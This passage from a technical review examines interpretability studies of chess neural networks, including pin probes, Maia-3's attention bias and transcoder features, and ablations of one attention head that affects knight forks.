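As a second control, the researchers scored each candidate move with the patch in place and checked whether the program's recommended move changed. It rarely did, although the patch changed the predicted value bucket much more often. The toy example below, with invented numbers, shows how both can be true. It assumes that the network's predicted bucket is the one containing Q.

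| Move | Q before the patch | Q after the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0% (bucket 80) | 60.0% (bucket 77) | −2.0 |
| B | 55.0% (bucket 71) | 53.5% (bucket 69) | −1.5 |
| C | 40.0% (bucket 52) | 38.0% (bucket 49) | −2.0 |

All three moves change bucket, so the bucket-flip rate is 100%, yet the program still plays A. If the patch changes the score of each move a by δ_a, then B overtakes A only when

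δ_B − δ_A > Q(A) − Q(B)

The left side is 0.5 in the table and the right side is 7. Any shift that all the moves share cancels out. A patch could easily produce such a shift, because a pin is part of the position whichever move the network is scoring. The patch may make the whole position look better or worse for the player to move. That would change the behaviour of a network built to predict who will win, but not the behaviour of this one, which chooses among moves.

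Counting changed moves can also mislead, because a patch can change the recommended move while barely changing the scores. If moves A and B score 56.0% and 55.8%, both are in bucket 72. A patch that shifts them to 55.9% and 56.1% makes B the recommendation, although both moves stay in that bucket. Ruoss and colleagues describe a case from actual play where such small differences decided the move. Their 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three but chose a mate in five, because both moves belonged in the top bucket. A changed move is most informative when the network originally preferred its first choice by a clear margin.

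### Different layers for reading and for patching

The probe was most accurate at one layer, and the patch had its largest effect at another. The researchers found this mismatch in both the 270-million-parameter network and a related 9-million-parameter network with half as many layers. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, though the two networks share their data and most of their design.

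Probe accuracy and the effect of a patch can peak at different layers. Probe accuracy depends on how easily a weighted sum can extract the pin at a given layer, while the effect of a patch depends on how later layers process the change. A pin may stay readable well after the last layer that uses it, and patching it there would accomplish little. But a patch close to the output may have a large effect because few layers remain to correct it. The network may still use pins despite this mismatch, but not necessarily at the layer where the probe is most accurate.

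*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) documents similar gaps between probe and intervention results in models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe using all the activations had perfect accuracy at every layer, which gave no clue about where an intervention would work. In BAGEL, a probe on a single direction found useful information, but intervening on that direction, or on a set of 16, had no selective effect.

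*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the searchless transformer, that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. The team probed the 270-million-parameter version for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts. Probe accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. The decline shows that the concepts became harder for the probes to extract. By that depth the network has nearly finished computing the score of one move, and it may already have used the concepts or re-encoded them, as AlphaZero may do with threats. Lomasov and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test either possibility.

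They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. For probes trained on ordinary chess, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns, but the probes might instead have learned shortcuts that work only in ordinary positions.

### Positions where the pin decides the move

There is good evidence that training makes absolute pins linearly readable in the searchless transformer, and that pushing activations along the pin direction changes the network's evaluations. Monroe and colleagues strengthen the first claim by finding pin features in Maia-3 without using labels. There is much less evidence that the change in evaluation comes from pins in particular, or that the pin direction usually determines which move the network recommends.

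The network has little reason to represent pins on its own pieces, because an external program supplies only legal moves and Ruoss and colleagues never trained it on any others. When they let it choose from all moves, it picked a legal one in just 0.5% of their test positions. Pins matter to it mainly because they limit the opponent's replies. For example, if Black's knight on e5 is absolutely pinned and no other Black piece attacks g4, White can safely put the queen there because the knight may not capture it.

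A sharper test would use positions like this one. If the network relies on the pin, a patch that removes it should sharply lower the score of the queen move and leave unrelated moves almost unchanged. The alignment placebo should not produce the same pattern. Such a test would also help interpret the rarity of changed moves. In most positions a pin doesn't determine the best move, so even a network that used pins perfectly would often recommend the same move after a patch removed one. A benchmark could be how often Stockfish's first choice changes when a small alteration to the board removes the pin.

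## Maia-3: attention shaped by piece movement, and features for forks and pins

Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder to split part of Maia-3's activations into features, then looked at what each feature responded to, whereas the pin study started with a concept and trained a probe to find it. Some of the features appear to mark pins, attacked knights and squares where a pawn could attack a piece. The researchers also gave the attention layers a separate component for board geometry, which helps explain how information about a distant piece reaches the square where it matters.

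### A network trained on human moves

Monroe and colleagues used their square-token design, Chessformer, for both Leela-CF and Maia-3. Leela-CF, the 191-million-parameter network that is probably BT4, learned from Leela's tree search. Maia-3 learned to predict human moves from blitz games played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most of those games come from average players, so the researchers sorted them into 22 rating bands and drew equally from each. They discarded every position after either player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

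The test set held 884,049 positions from 2022. It left out the first ten moves of each game, which a network can easily memorize, and positions where the player was short of time. The top choice of the 79-million-parameter version of Maia-3 matched the human move 57.1% of the time. The previous best was 55.9%, from Allie, a 355-million-parameter network that also used search. No model could reach 100%, because players of the same rating choose different moves in the same position. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%.

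Some of Maia-3's accuracy comes from clues about the player in earlier positions. When Monroe and colleagues removed the seven previous positions from the input of the 5-million-parameter version, its accuracy fell from 55.4% to 54.0%, with the largest losses at low ratings.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, reproduced the 57.1% figure and beat Maia-3 with a network of the same design that also takes the clock as an input. On games from May 2026, filtered by Maia-3's method, the new network scored 57.88% and Maia-3 scored 57.46%. The gap grew to 4.92 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. Maia-3's training excluded most such positions, so its features are a poor guide to how people play or miss forks when they are short of time.

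### How the bias enters attention

Chessformer adds a number, called the geometric attention bias, to each attention score to provide information about where the squares are, which the attention formulas alone lack. It recomputes these numbers for every board position.

Each layer first summarizes the whole position as a short list of numbers. In the largest Maia-3, a learned map reduces each square's 1,024 numbers to 32. The layer then joins the results for all 64 squares into one list of 2,048 numbers and reduces that list to 128.

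The layer then turns the summary into 128 mixing weights for each of its 32 heads. The weights apply to 128 templates, which are 64-by-64 grids with an entry for every pair of squares. All the heads in all the layers share these templates, but each head mixes them differently:

B_h = Σ_m c_hm T_m

Here T_m is a template, c_hm is the weight that head *h* gives it in this position, and B_h is the resulting grid of biases. The head adds its grid to the usual dot-product scores e_ij:

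biased score = e_ij + B_h(i, j)

The exponential formula given earlier, called the softmax, then turns the biased scores into weights, so adding to a score multiplies the weight.

Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a White rook on c1 and a pinned Black knight on c5. The dot product gives high scores to important pieces wherever they stand, and the bias gives high scores to squares a rook's move from c1. The knight on c5 gets high scores from both, so the rook's square receives information mainly from there. To use invented numbers, suppose the dot product gives 2 to both the knight and a Black queen on e7, while the bias adds 2 for c5 and subtracts 2 for e7. The totals are 4 and 0, so the knight's attention weight is about 55 times the queen's (e⁴ ≈ 55).

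A pinned knight is a good target for a rook because it can't easily move away. But the illustration doesn't show that this head detects pins, because an unpinned knight with the same dot product would give the same sum.

The idea came from the Leela project (Lc0), which called it "smolgen". A fixed bias for each pair of squares made Leela's networks play as if they were 50% larger. Computing the bias from the position added about as much again, but reduced speed by 10%. The gain is smaller in Maia-3, where a 5-million-parameter network reached 55.4% accuracy with the bias, compared with 54.7% when it learned a fixed vector for each square instead.

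### What stays fixed and what follows the board

To find out what each of the two components contributes, Monroe and colleagues computed Maia-3's attention maps on 30,000 positions from Lichess blitz games. Each row of a map holds one receiving square's scores for all 64 sending squares. They measured how strongly rows for the same receiving square correlate across positions, and how strongly rows for different receiving squares correlate within one position.

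| Rows compared | Geometric bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same receiving square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different receiving squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias for c1 looks much the same from one game to the next, but has almost nothing in common with the bias for d1. The dot product, by contrast, changes with the board, but within a given position it gives high scores to roughly the same senders whichever square is receiving. So the dot product mostly carries information about which pieces matter at the moment, and the bias mostly determines which squares receive information from them.

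This arrangement would suit detecting a fork. In the earlier example, a knight-shaped bias links e7 to both c8 and g8, and a dot product that favours kings and queens would move information about both targets to e7. One head could do this without representing any future move. A later experiment ablates a knight-shaped head in Maia-3 to see whether forks depend on it.

The evidence that piece movement shapes attention comes from looking at the maps. The correlations don't show this, since any pattern that was fixed for each square and different between squares would produce similar figures. The correlations are also averages over all heads, which could hide some that work differently.

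The bias has a between-position correlation of 0.770, so it could still adapt to the position. In Leela-CF, the bias of L14H11 covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and concentrates on king moves late in the game, when the king can usually leave its shelter and take part. Monroe and Chalmers found no such shift in their 2024 network, which used fixed position vectors and whose heads kept their patterns even after the relevant piece had left the board. This difference is consistent with the idea that a computed bias lets a network reuse a head for a new purpose, but the evidence for the shift in Leela-CF is only two maps from one head.

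Leela-CF computes its summary from the average of the 64 square vectors, without the step that keeps the squares separate. An average probably preserves how many pieces are left better than where they are, which may explain why this bias follows the stage of the game.

### Features from two middle layers

Monroe and colleagues next trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. In this kind of transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied to language models at Anthropic, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. The Maia-3 version covers only layers 3 and 4, which are the fourth and fifth of eight because the numbering starts at zero. Leaving out constant terms, it computes:

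z₃ = ReLU(W₃x₃ − τ₃), z₄ = ReLU(W₄x₄ − τ₄)

ŷ₃ = D₃₃z₃

ŷ₄ = D₃₄z₃ + D₄₄z₄

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold τ. The cross-layer matrix D₃₄ lets features from layer 3 help reproduce the output of layer 4. Training rewards accurate outputs and penalizes active features.

The result has 8,192 features and reproduces the two layers' outputs with a mean squared error of 1.6%. Monroe and colleagues give its sparsity as 0.90. If that means 90% of the features are inactive on a typical square, about 800 are active, compared with 30 per layer in Lin and colleagues' transcoder for BT4.

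Every activation belongs to a square, so a researcher can see where on the board a feature is active as well as which boards activate it. Monroe and colleagues found that some features made no sense from the boards alone but became clear once they looked at which squares were active.

### Forty labelled features

The paper's appendix labels the first 20 features from each of the two layers, based on the squares where each feature was most active. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample of the features in those layers. But the researchers chose the layers partly because they seemed the most interpretable, so it isn't a random sample of the whole network.

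Of the 40 features, 31 have an intelligible label, 18 in layer 3 and 13 in layer 4. Six are marked as not interpretable, one is marked as not fully interpretable, and two have no label. For a random sample of this size, 31 out of 40 is compatible with a true share of about 62% to 88%. The count is also generous, because two of the 31 labels join unrelated things. One, for example, covers both a rook in the corner and a square that a centre pawn can move to. Two other features have practically the same label, a square that pawns of both sides control.

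Seven of the labels bear on forks, pins and the attacks that make them up.

| Feature | Where it is most active |
|---|---|
| L3F0000 | A square to which the player to move can advance a pawn and attack an enemy bishop |
| L4F0011 | An enemy pawn that attacks, or threatens to attack, the player's bishop or knight |
| L3F0001 | The player's own knight, usually under attack |
| L3F0018 | An enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and an enemy bishop defends |
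| L3F0009 | An enemy bishop or knight on the edge of the board, pinned to an enemy rook |
| L4F0005 | An enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop |
| L3F0012 | A square where the player's knight can give check |

Monroe and colleagues write that many features correspond to tactical patterns "such as forks and pins", but none of the 40 published labels mentions a fork, so there is no example to examine. The claim could still be true, because if 7% of the features (more than 500) responded to forks, a random sample of 40 would miss them all about one time in twenty.

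The closest feature is L3F0012, which covers half of a royal fork. With White's knight on d5 and Black's king on g8, it should be active on both e7 and f6. Only Ne7+ wins the queen, so the network would need other information to tell the two squares apart.

L3F0000 also marks a possible move. If White has a pawn on h2 and Black has a bishop on g4, the feature should be active on h3, an empty square from which the pawn would attack the bishop. This is useful to represent but doesn't require look-ahead, because the network can detect this pattern from the current board as a fixed arrangement of a pawn, an empty square and a bishop.

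The other two features often concern the same knight. Suppose White has a bishop on g5, and Black has a knight on f6, a queen on d8 and nothing on e7. The bishop pins the knight to the queen, so L4F0005 should be active on f6. The knight can still legally move and leave the queen to be captured, so the pin isn't absolute. The label would also fit an absolute pin, such as a bishop on b5 pinning a knight on c6 to a king on e8. L3F0009 concerns pins to a rook, so neither pin feature is specific to absolute pins.

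Suppose Black's other bishop moves from f8 to e7. The pin is gone, but White's bishop still attacks the knight and a Black bishop now defends it, which matches the label of L3F0018. If both labels are right, this move should switch L4F0005 off and L3F0018 on. If L4F0005 stays active, "knight attacked by a bishop" would be a better name for it.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Monroe and colleagues report no such comparisons. They named each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly, and bishops that attack knights from g5 or b5 very often pin them. The top examples of a feature for any attacked knight could therefore be mostly pinned knights. The alignment placebo in the searchless transformer showed a similar ambiguity between a pin and something that usually accompanies it.

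Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, call judging features by their strongest activations imperfect but reasonable. Later papers are more critical. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says that checking a label against only the strongest activations ignores all other inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) calls the practice flawed because it doesn't test weaker activations or whether every input that fits the label activates the unit. It proposes correlating the label with the activations across all inputs. This is unusually easy in chess, since a short program can find every pinned knight in a million positions. Lin and colleagues do check Leela's features against the rules.

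Comparing Maia-3 with an untrained network would also be useful, because a high automated interpretability score may not show that a feature came from training (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Random weights could easily yield a feature for "enemy knight", because the input already contains that fact. They seem much less likely to yield one for a pinned knight, but nobody has published this comparison for Maia-3.

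The square where a feature is active can also be a misleading guide to what the feature represents. The Lc0 project found that about half the attention heads in layer 12 of BT4 gave weight to b2, b4 and a3 for no visible reason, and suggested that the network might use those squares to store information about the whole board. If Maia-3 does something similar, a feature active on b4 may represent something about the whole board rather than about b4.

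Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary. They did not test any feature causally, by removing it or steering with it, so it remains unknown whether L4F0005 affects the moves that Maia-3 predicts. The transcoder's accuracy isn't enough to show this, because an accurate transcoder may compute the same output in a different way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step rules. In a chess network, that error could make a calculation look like pattern recognition. Ameisen and colleagues guard against it by changing features in the original model and checking that later features and the output respond as predicted. Other researchers could try the same on Maia-3, since the model card for CSSLab's *Maia3-5M* lists the transcoder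 code as part of the public release.

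## One attention head and the knight fork

In July and August 2026, David Litman published three posts on the forum LessWrong that causally tested one part of Maia-3. This was Litman's first interpretability project, and it was done independently. Litman wanted to find the part of the network that produces knight forks, and by the second post the best candidate was a single attention head that seemed responsible for them. Litman dropped that description in the third post because removing the head made almost no difference to forks by pawns.

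The network is the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, the smallest of the three main sizes. It has eight layers with eight heads each. For the first two posts, Litman set the player's rating to 2700, which falls in the highest rating band that Monroe and colleagues used in training, an open-ended one for games above 2600.

### Where the fork's logit jumps

Litman searched thousands of Lichess games for royal forks by knights and kept 500 in which the knight captured nothing and the opponent could not immediately capture the knight. Human players had played all these forks, so the sample may contain few that are hard to see.

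To see how a fork's score develops through the network, Litman applied the logit lens at 18 points: the input, the attention and feed-forward outputs in each of the eight layers, and the final output. Litman then noted the first point where the fork's logit rose above +2.5, a cut-off Litman admits was somewhat arbitrary.

For about 92% of the forks, that point came directly after the attention step of layer 5, the sixth of the eight layers. Attention is a likely place for such a jump, since a fork depends on information from several squares. Some forks reached that point much earlier, after the attention step of layer 1. In one of them, a pawn, a bishop and a rook guarded the landing square, and Litman suspects that early layers register when a square is well protected.

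One head in layer 5, L5H5, stood out on the attention maps. In Litman's example position, 23.8% of its attention from the knight's square went to the landing square, compared with 1.6% under an even spread over the board. The head's geometric attention bias has the shape of a knight's move. For Ne7+, a head like this could bring information about the king and queen to e7, and information about e7 to d5. The vectors at e7 and d5 determine the move's logit.

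### Removing half of the fork

The jump in layer 5 may have nothing to do with forks. A move that wins the queen is usually the best move, so layer 5 might be where the network gives any strong move its high score. Every move in the sample was also a knight move and a check, which could also explain the jump. Litman distinguished between some of these explanations by measuring the second-best move in the same positions, and by editing the board so that the same knight move made only one of its two threats.

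The table below shows how the edits would work in the example with White's knight on d5, Black's king on g8 and Black's queen on c8. The last column gives the share of moves in Litman's sample whose logit first passed +2.5 after layer 5's attention.

| Condition | Edit to the example | What Ne7 attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | None | King and queen | 92% |
| Check only | Remove the queen from c8 | King | About 70% |
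| Queen attack only | Move the king from g8 to h8 | Queen | 32% |
| Neither | Make both edits | Nothing | 6% |
| Second-best move | None, but measure a different move | Varies | 18% |

The king has to go on a square where the new position is legal, the knight's move doesn't give check or uncover one from another piece, and the king doesn't guard the knight's landing square. In the example, h8 meets these conditions, but f8 doesn't because a king there could capture the knight on e7.

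The second-best moves crossed the line at many different depths, which Litman took as very strong evidence that layer 5 is not simply where good moves emerge. The evidence is weaker than that because the second-best move often belongs to another piece, so a layer that mattered only for knight moves would produce the same gap. The "neither" condition controls for this better because it keeps the piece and both of its squares. Only 6% of those moves crossed at layer 5, so being a knight move isn't enough to make a move cross there.

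Litman was dismayed at first to find that about 70% of the checks still crossed at the same point with the queen gone, even though the move no longer forked anything. Only 172 of the 500 edited moves (34%) were still the network's top choice, which means it would not have played many of the moves that crossed there. Litman provisionally concluded that layer 5 resolves forcing moves in general, and that a fork is the clearest case because it adds an attack on the queen to the check.

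These shares are hard to interpret because crossing a fixed cut-off depends on both when a move's logit rises and how high it ends. Suppose, for illustration, that every move has reached 40% of its final logit before layer 5's attention and 80% after it. A fork that ends at 6 goes from 2.4 to 4.8 and crosses the cut-off there. An ordinary move that ends at 3 goes from 1.2 to 2.4 and crosses later, and one that ends at 2 never crosses. All three moves develop at the same depth, but only the fork counts towards the layer 5 share. In a later study of a larger Maia-3, Litman replaced the cut-off with the point where a move reaches 75% of its final logit, which would place all three moves at layer 5's attention.

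Another difficulty is that the fork in Litman's example position is also checkmate. Black's knight lands on f2, where it attacks the queen on d3 and the king on h1, and the move would still be mate without the queen. Litman noticed this and switched to a fork that isn't mate in the third post. But the search that collected the 500 forks had not excluded mates, so some of the 172 moves that remained top-ranked may have done so because they were still checkmate.

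### Adding up two threats

With all four versions of a position, Litman could ask whether the network scores a fork as a unit or as the sum of a check and an attack on the queen. In reply to a reader of *Watch a chess transformer think*, a post presenting an early version of the software, Litman put the idea simply: take one of the forked pieces off the board and see what the same move scores without it. The full comparison uses all four logits:

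I = fork − check only − queen attack only + neither

Suppose the knight move has a basic score b, the check adds c and the attack on the queen adds q. If these effects simply add, the logits are b + c + q for the fork, b + c for the check alone, b + q for the queen attack alone and b for neither, so I is zero. The formula adds the last logit back because subtracting the two single-threat logits removes b twice. If the network also has a dedicated representation of the fork that raises the score by x, then I equals x. For example, if the logits are −2 for neither threat, 1 for the check alone and 2 for the queen attack alone, the additive prediction for the fork is 5. An actual logit of 6.5 would make I equal to 1.5.

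The quantity I stayed near zero through most of the network and rose only at the end, to about 1.5 logits. Litman concluded that the fork is mostly a sum of its parts, and left open whether the late rise means anything. Litman had expected a positive result, because a royal fork is rare but wins a queen, and research on how networks pack many features into limited space suggests that they tend to give such patterns a direction of their own. Litman also drew on human experience, since a fork seems to Litman to come to mind whole.

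In the early layers, none of the four moves has much of a score yet, so the differences between their scores are near zero whatever the network does later. The comparison only becomes informative around layer 5, where the scores separate, and it matters most at the final output, which determines the move. There, an extra 1.5 logits multiplies the fork's odds against any rival move by about 4.5.

It may still not come from a dedicated fork feature. The policy multiplies a source vector q by a destination vector k. Suppose the check changes them by q_c and k_c, the attack on the queen changes them by q_q and k_q, and these changes simply add up within each vector. Working through the four products gives

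I = (q_c · k_q + q_q · k_c) / √d

which can be positive even though neither vector contains anything specific to forks. The reverse is also possible, since a fork feature could exist where the logit lens misses it. Litman hoped to settle the matter with Monroe and colleagues' transcoder but had not been able to get it.

Of the three explanations of a fork in the opening example, this result best fits the one in which the network detects two threats and adds them. In real chess the threats don't simply add, but a network could still play forks well this way, because adding logits multiplies odds. If a check and an attack on the queen each multiply the odds of a knight move by ten, together they multiply them by a hundred, which is often enough to make the fork the top-ranked move.

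### Taking the head out

Until then, Litman had only read the network's activations. To test whether L5H5 causes the fork's high score, Litman removed the head's contribution and ran the rest of the network.

This is easy to get wrong. Each head *h* in an attention layer produces its own output z_h, and the layer passes all of them through a shared output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream:

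layer output = Σ_h z_h W_h

Here W_h is the part of the matrix that belongs to head *h*. Each number in the layer's output then mixes contributions from every head, so setting an eighth of those numbers to zero does not remove one head out of eight. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2, a small language model. The faulty and correct methods gave almost unrelated rankings of the heads (a correlation of 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap. Litman avoided the problem by computing z_5 W_5 from the network's weights and subtracting only that.

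Across 100 forks, removing L5H5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Removing any other head in layer 5 changed it by at most 0.14 on average. If the scores of all other moves stayed the same, a drop of 2.94 would lower a fork's probability from 90% to 32%. The fork stopped being the network's first choice in 62 of the 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head in the layer. The third post reports a drop of 2.78, also for 100 forks, and doesn't explain the difference. It also reports a test of every head in the network on 300 forks, in which L5H5 again had by far the largest effect.

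The 11 changed moves show that a head can matter even when its average effect is small. A head that raises the logits of some forks and lowers those of others would have an average effect near zero, and a head that affects only a rival move can change which move ranks first without changing the fork's logit. Even so, the difference between 2.94 and 0.14 leaves little doubt that these forks depend on L5H5 in some way.

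A model can depend on a head for a task even if the head isn't specialized for it. Huang picked five heads in GPT-2 that mattered for copying a repeated word, and on new examples they had a much larger effect than randomly chosen heads. But Huang could not reliably show that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, an unrelated task. The evidence was suggestive in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Litman's second post gave ablation figures only for knight forks, so it left open whether L5H5, which has a knight-shaped bias, mattered for forks or for knight moves in general.

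### Pawn forks and hollow threats

For comparison, in *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, Litman collected 250 pawn forks of the king and queen. Removing L5H5 raised the fork's logit by 0.10 on average. No single head dominated in a test of all the heads on 300 pawn forks. So L5H5 is not a general fork detector. The forcing-move explanation also fails, because a pawn fork of the king and queen is just as forcing.

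This may have a simple geometric explanation. When a pawn forks two pieces, they stand diagonally in front of it, and the pawn has just moved straight ahead or one square diagonally. None of these squares is a knight's move from the landing square, so a head with a knight-shaped bias has little information to bring there. But the shape of a bias does not prove what a head does. Litman found another head whose bias looks just like a bishop's moves but has no connection with the point where bishop moves become readable.

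Litman next tested what L5H5 responds to in knight moves that are not forks. He collected 400 moves for each of four kinds of "hollow" threat, in which the knight attacks a piece that is defended or not worth attacking, such as a rook that can move away. The table gives the change in the move's logit when L5H5 is missing. A negative figure means the head had been raising the move's score, and a positive figure means it had been lowering it. The ± figures are standard errors.

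| Move | Change without L5H5 |
|---|---|
| Royal fork by a knight | −2.94 (−2.78 in the third post) |
| Royal fork by a pawn | +0.10 |
| Hollow knight attack on a pawn | −0.11 ± 0.03 |
| Hollow knight attack on a bishop | −0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Hollow knight attack on a rook | +0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Hollow knight attack on a queen | +0.56 ± 0.03 |

The head lowers the scores of hollow threats more as the target becomes more valuable, and it seems to raise the scores of real threats more as the target becomes more valuable. In one position, a knight drove the queen away and settled on a strong central square, and removing the head lowered that move's score by 1.13 logits. On a similar board, removing it lowered the score of a royal fork by 2.01. Litman concluded that L5H5 responds to the value of the threat a knight move really makes. The evidence on hollow threats comes from 1,600 moves, but the comparison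 between a sound attack on the queen and a fork comes from only two.

### Good, bad and pointless knight moves

For the last experiment, Litman classified knight moves as good or bad and as attacking or quiet. A good move was the network's first choice, and a bad one ranked tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2%. An attacking move created a new threat against a piece that was undefended or worth more than the knight, and a quiet move created no new attack. Litman left out captures, checks and blunders. The figures again show how each kind of move changed without L5H5.

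| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bad | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The largest of the four effects is on bad quiet moves, which Litman calls pointless, such as moving a knight off a key central square for no reason. The head lowers their scores 2.93 times as much as those of bad attacking moves. Litman therefore renamed the supposed fork detector a "knight move auditor", which raises the scores of knight moves that make real threats and, above all, lowers the scores of aimless ones. Litman also cautiously compares this to the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's research on how chess masters think. In Litman's account, masters stand out less for deep calculation than for how quickly they dismiss bad moves.

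The first half of the new name is well supported. L5H5 affects knight moves strongly and pawn forks hardly at all, and its effect depends on what the knight attacks. Litman writes that it does not affect any other piece's moves, but gives figures only for pawns. The second half, that the head mainly audits pointless moves, has several weaknesses.

One problem is that the last two experiments don't define a threat consistently. In the last experiment, a knight's attack on a rook or queen counts as a real threat even if the piece is defended, because the piece is worth more than the knight. In the experiment before it, the same attack could count as hollow. For example, if Black had a rook on f8 guarding the queen on c8, White's Nb6 would seem to qualify as both real and hollow.

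The four averages also don't show that pointless moves are a special case. Making an attack shifts the figure by −0.37 for good moves and by −0.51 for bad ones. Applying Litman's interaction formula to the table gives 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.10, which is compatible with zero. The head's effect thus looks like the sum of two effects, one for how highly the network rates a move and a smaller one for whether the move attacks something. Pointless moves score lowest because they lack both. Given these standard errors, the true value of the 2.93 ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.

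A more serious problem is that "good" and "bad" come from the policy, which L5H5 helps to produce. Sorting moves by their final scores will tend to put those that the head happened to raise among the good and those it happened to lower among the bad. This would occur even if the head's contributions had nothing to do with chess. Suppose they were random, normally distributed and independent of everything else in the network, and accounted for a share s of the variation in the logits of knight moves. For moves with a final logit L, the head's average contribution would then be

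s × (L − average logit)

If s is 10%, the head would account, on average, for 0.5 of the lead of moves that scored 5 logits above the average, and for 0.5 of the deficit of moves 5 logits below it. Removing the head would lower the first group by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the averages in Litman's table are close to them, at about −0.49 for good moves and +0.53 for bad ones. A random head would not explain why attacking moves differ from quiet ones, or an effect on forks as large as 2.94. But the contrast between good and bad moves, on which the word "auditor" depends, is partly built into the test. Judging the moves with Stockfish would remove this circularity and separate sound moves from merely popular ones.

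The effect sizes also count against the new name. L5H5 raises a royal fork's score by almost four times as much as it lowers a pointless move's. Litman allows for this by calling the suppression of pointless moves the head's largest effect apart from forks. Most positions offer several pointless knight moves and very few contain a royal fork, which could justify the name. But each pointless move starts with a probability of at most 2%, and removing the head would raise a 2% move only to about 4%. Litman did not add up the effect over all knight moves in ordinary positions, which a claim about the head's main role would require.

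### What removal does to the rest of the network

Whether a head "supports" or "suppresses" a move also depends on what it is compared with. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models trained to reason, divides a head's output into its average over many inputs and its variation around that average. Litman removed the head entirely, which takes away both parts. The usual alternative, described in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation.

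For L5H5, the choice of baseline could reverse the label. In Litman's figures, the head adds about 0.67 to a good attacking move and subtracts 0.78 from a pointless one, both compared with no contribution. Most legal knight moves are probably closer to the pointless kind. If the head subtracts 0.6 from a knight move on average, then compared with that average it adds about 1.3 to the good attack and subtracts only about 0.2 from the pointless move. The head then appears to promote strong knight moves. Both descriptions are consistent with the policy, because the relative probabilities of knight moves depend only on the differences between their logits.

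Removing L5H5 completely may also put the network in a state that never occurs in play. Layers 6 and 7 were trained with L5H5 present, so part of the fork's lost score may come from how they handle an unfamiliar input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if the unnatural state activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't tell which has happened, since nobody knows the true mechanism of a real network in advance.

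General damage to the network would be a poor explanation for the fork result, because removing other heads in layer 5 had little effect and pawn forks were almost unaffected. It better explains the table of good and bad moves. A network that judges knight moves less well will score the best ones lower and the worst ones higher, which is the pattern Litman found. Repeating this comparison with other heads removed would be a natural control, but Litman reports it only for L5H5.

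The two-by-two board edits suggest a less disruptive test than deleting L5H5's output. A researcher could run the network on the board with neither threat, copy the head's output, and substitute it while the network evaluates the real fork. The substituted output would be one the head produces in ordinary positions, and only its information about the threats would be wrong. If the fork lost most of its 2.94 logits, the head would be carrying information about what the knight attacks. If it lost very little, L5H5 would be boosting any knight move between those squares by about the same amount. Litman has released the code as an open library, chessformer_lens, which can already remove heads and read logits at each depth.

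Nothing L5H5 seems to do requires looking ahead to the opponent's reply. The king and queen are already on the board, and a head that collects information from squares a knight's move away can find them there. Litman's sample includes only forks in which the knight is safe from capture, so it can't show whether the head does more than this. The earlier position with a Black bishop on b4 would be a better test, because the same fork loses a knight there. The square b4 is a knight's move from d5, though not from e7, so L5H5 could move information about the bishop to d5. If the head still raised the fork's score by nearly 3 logits in that position, it would be responding to the threats alone, and some other part of the network would have to lower the score again.

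## Turning up the skill setting: which parts different forks share

The tests on L5H5 used a rating of 2700, but Maia-3 also imitates much weaker players with the same weights. In a September 2026 paper on the 23-million-parameter version, Litman removed each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2500. The results show which heads matter more as the rating rises, and whether forks by different pieces depend on the same heads.

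### The rating as an input

Monroe and colleagues represent each player's rating as a vector of 128 numbers. During training, the network learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000. A rating of k gets a mixture of the two:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

For a rating of 700, γ is 4300/5000, or 0.86, so the vector is 86% weak and 14% strong. For 2500, it is half of each. Nobody has a rating near 5000, so e_strong only marks the far end of the line from weak to strong, and going from 700 to 2500 covers 36% of that line. A single number could carry the same information, but vectors could later represent the styles of individual players too.

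The input for every square contains both players' vectors along with the board information. Because the map from input to token is linear, raising the rating adds the same vector to every token, whatever stands on the square. Any difference between a fork at a rating of 700 and the same fork at 2500 comes from how the layers process the added vector.

### An average depth for a move

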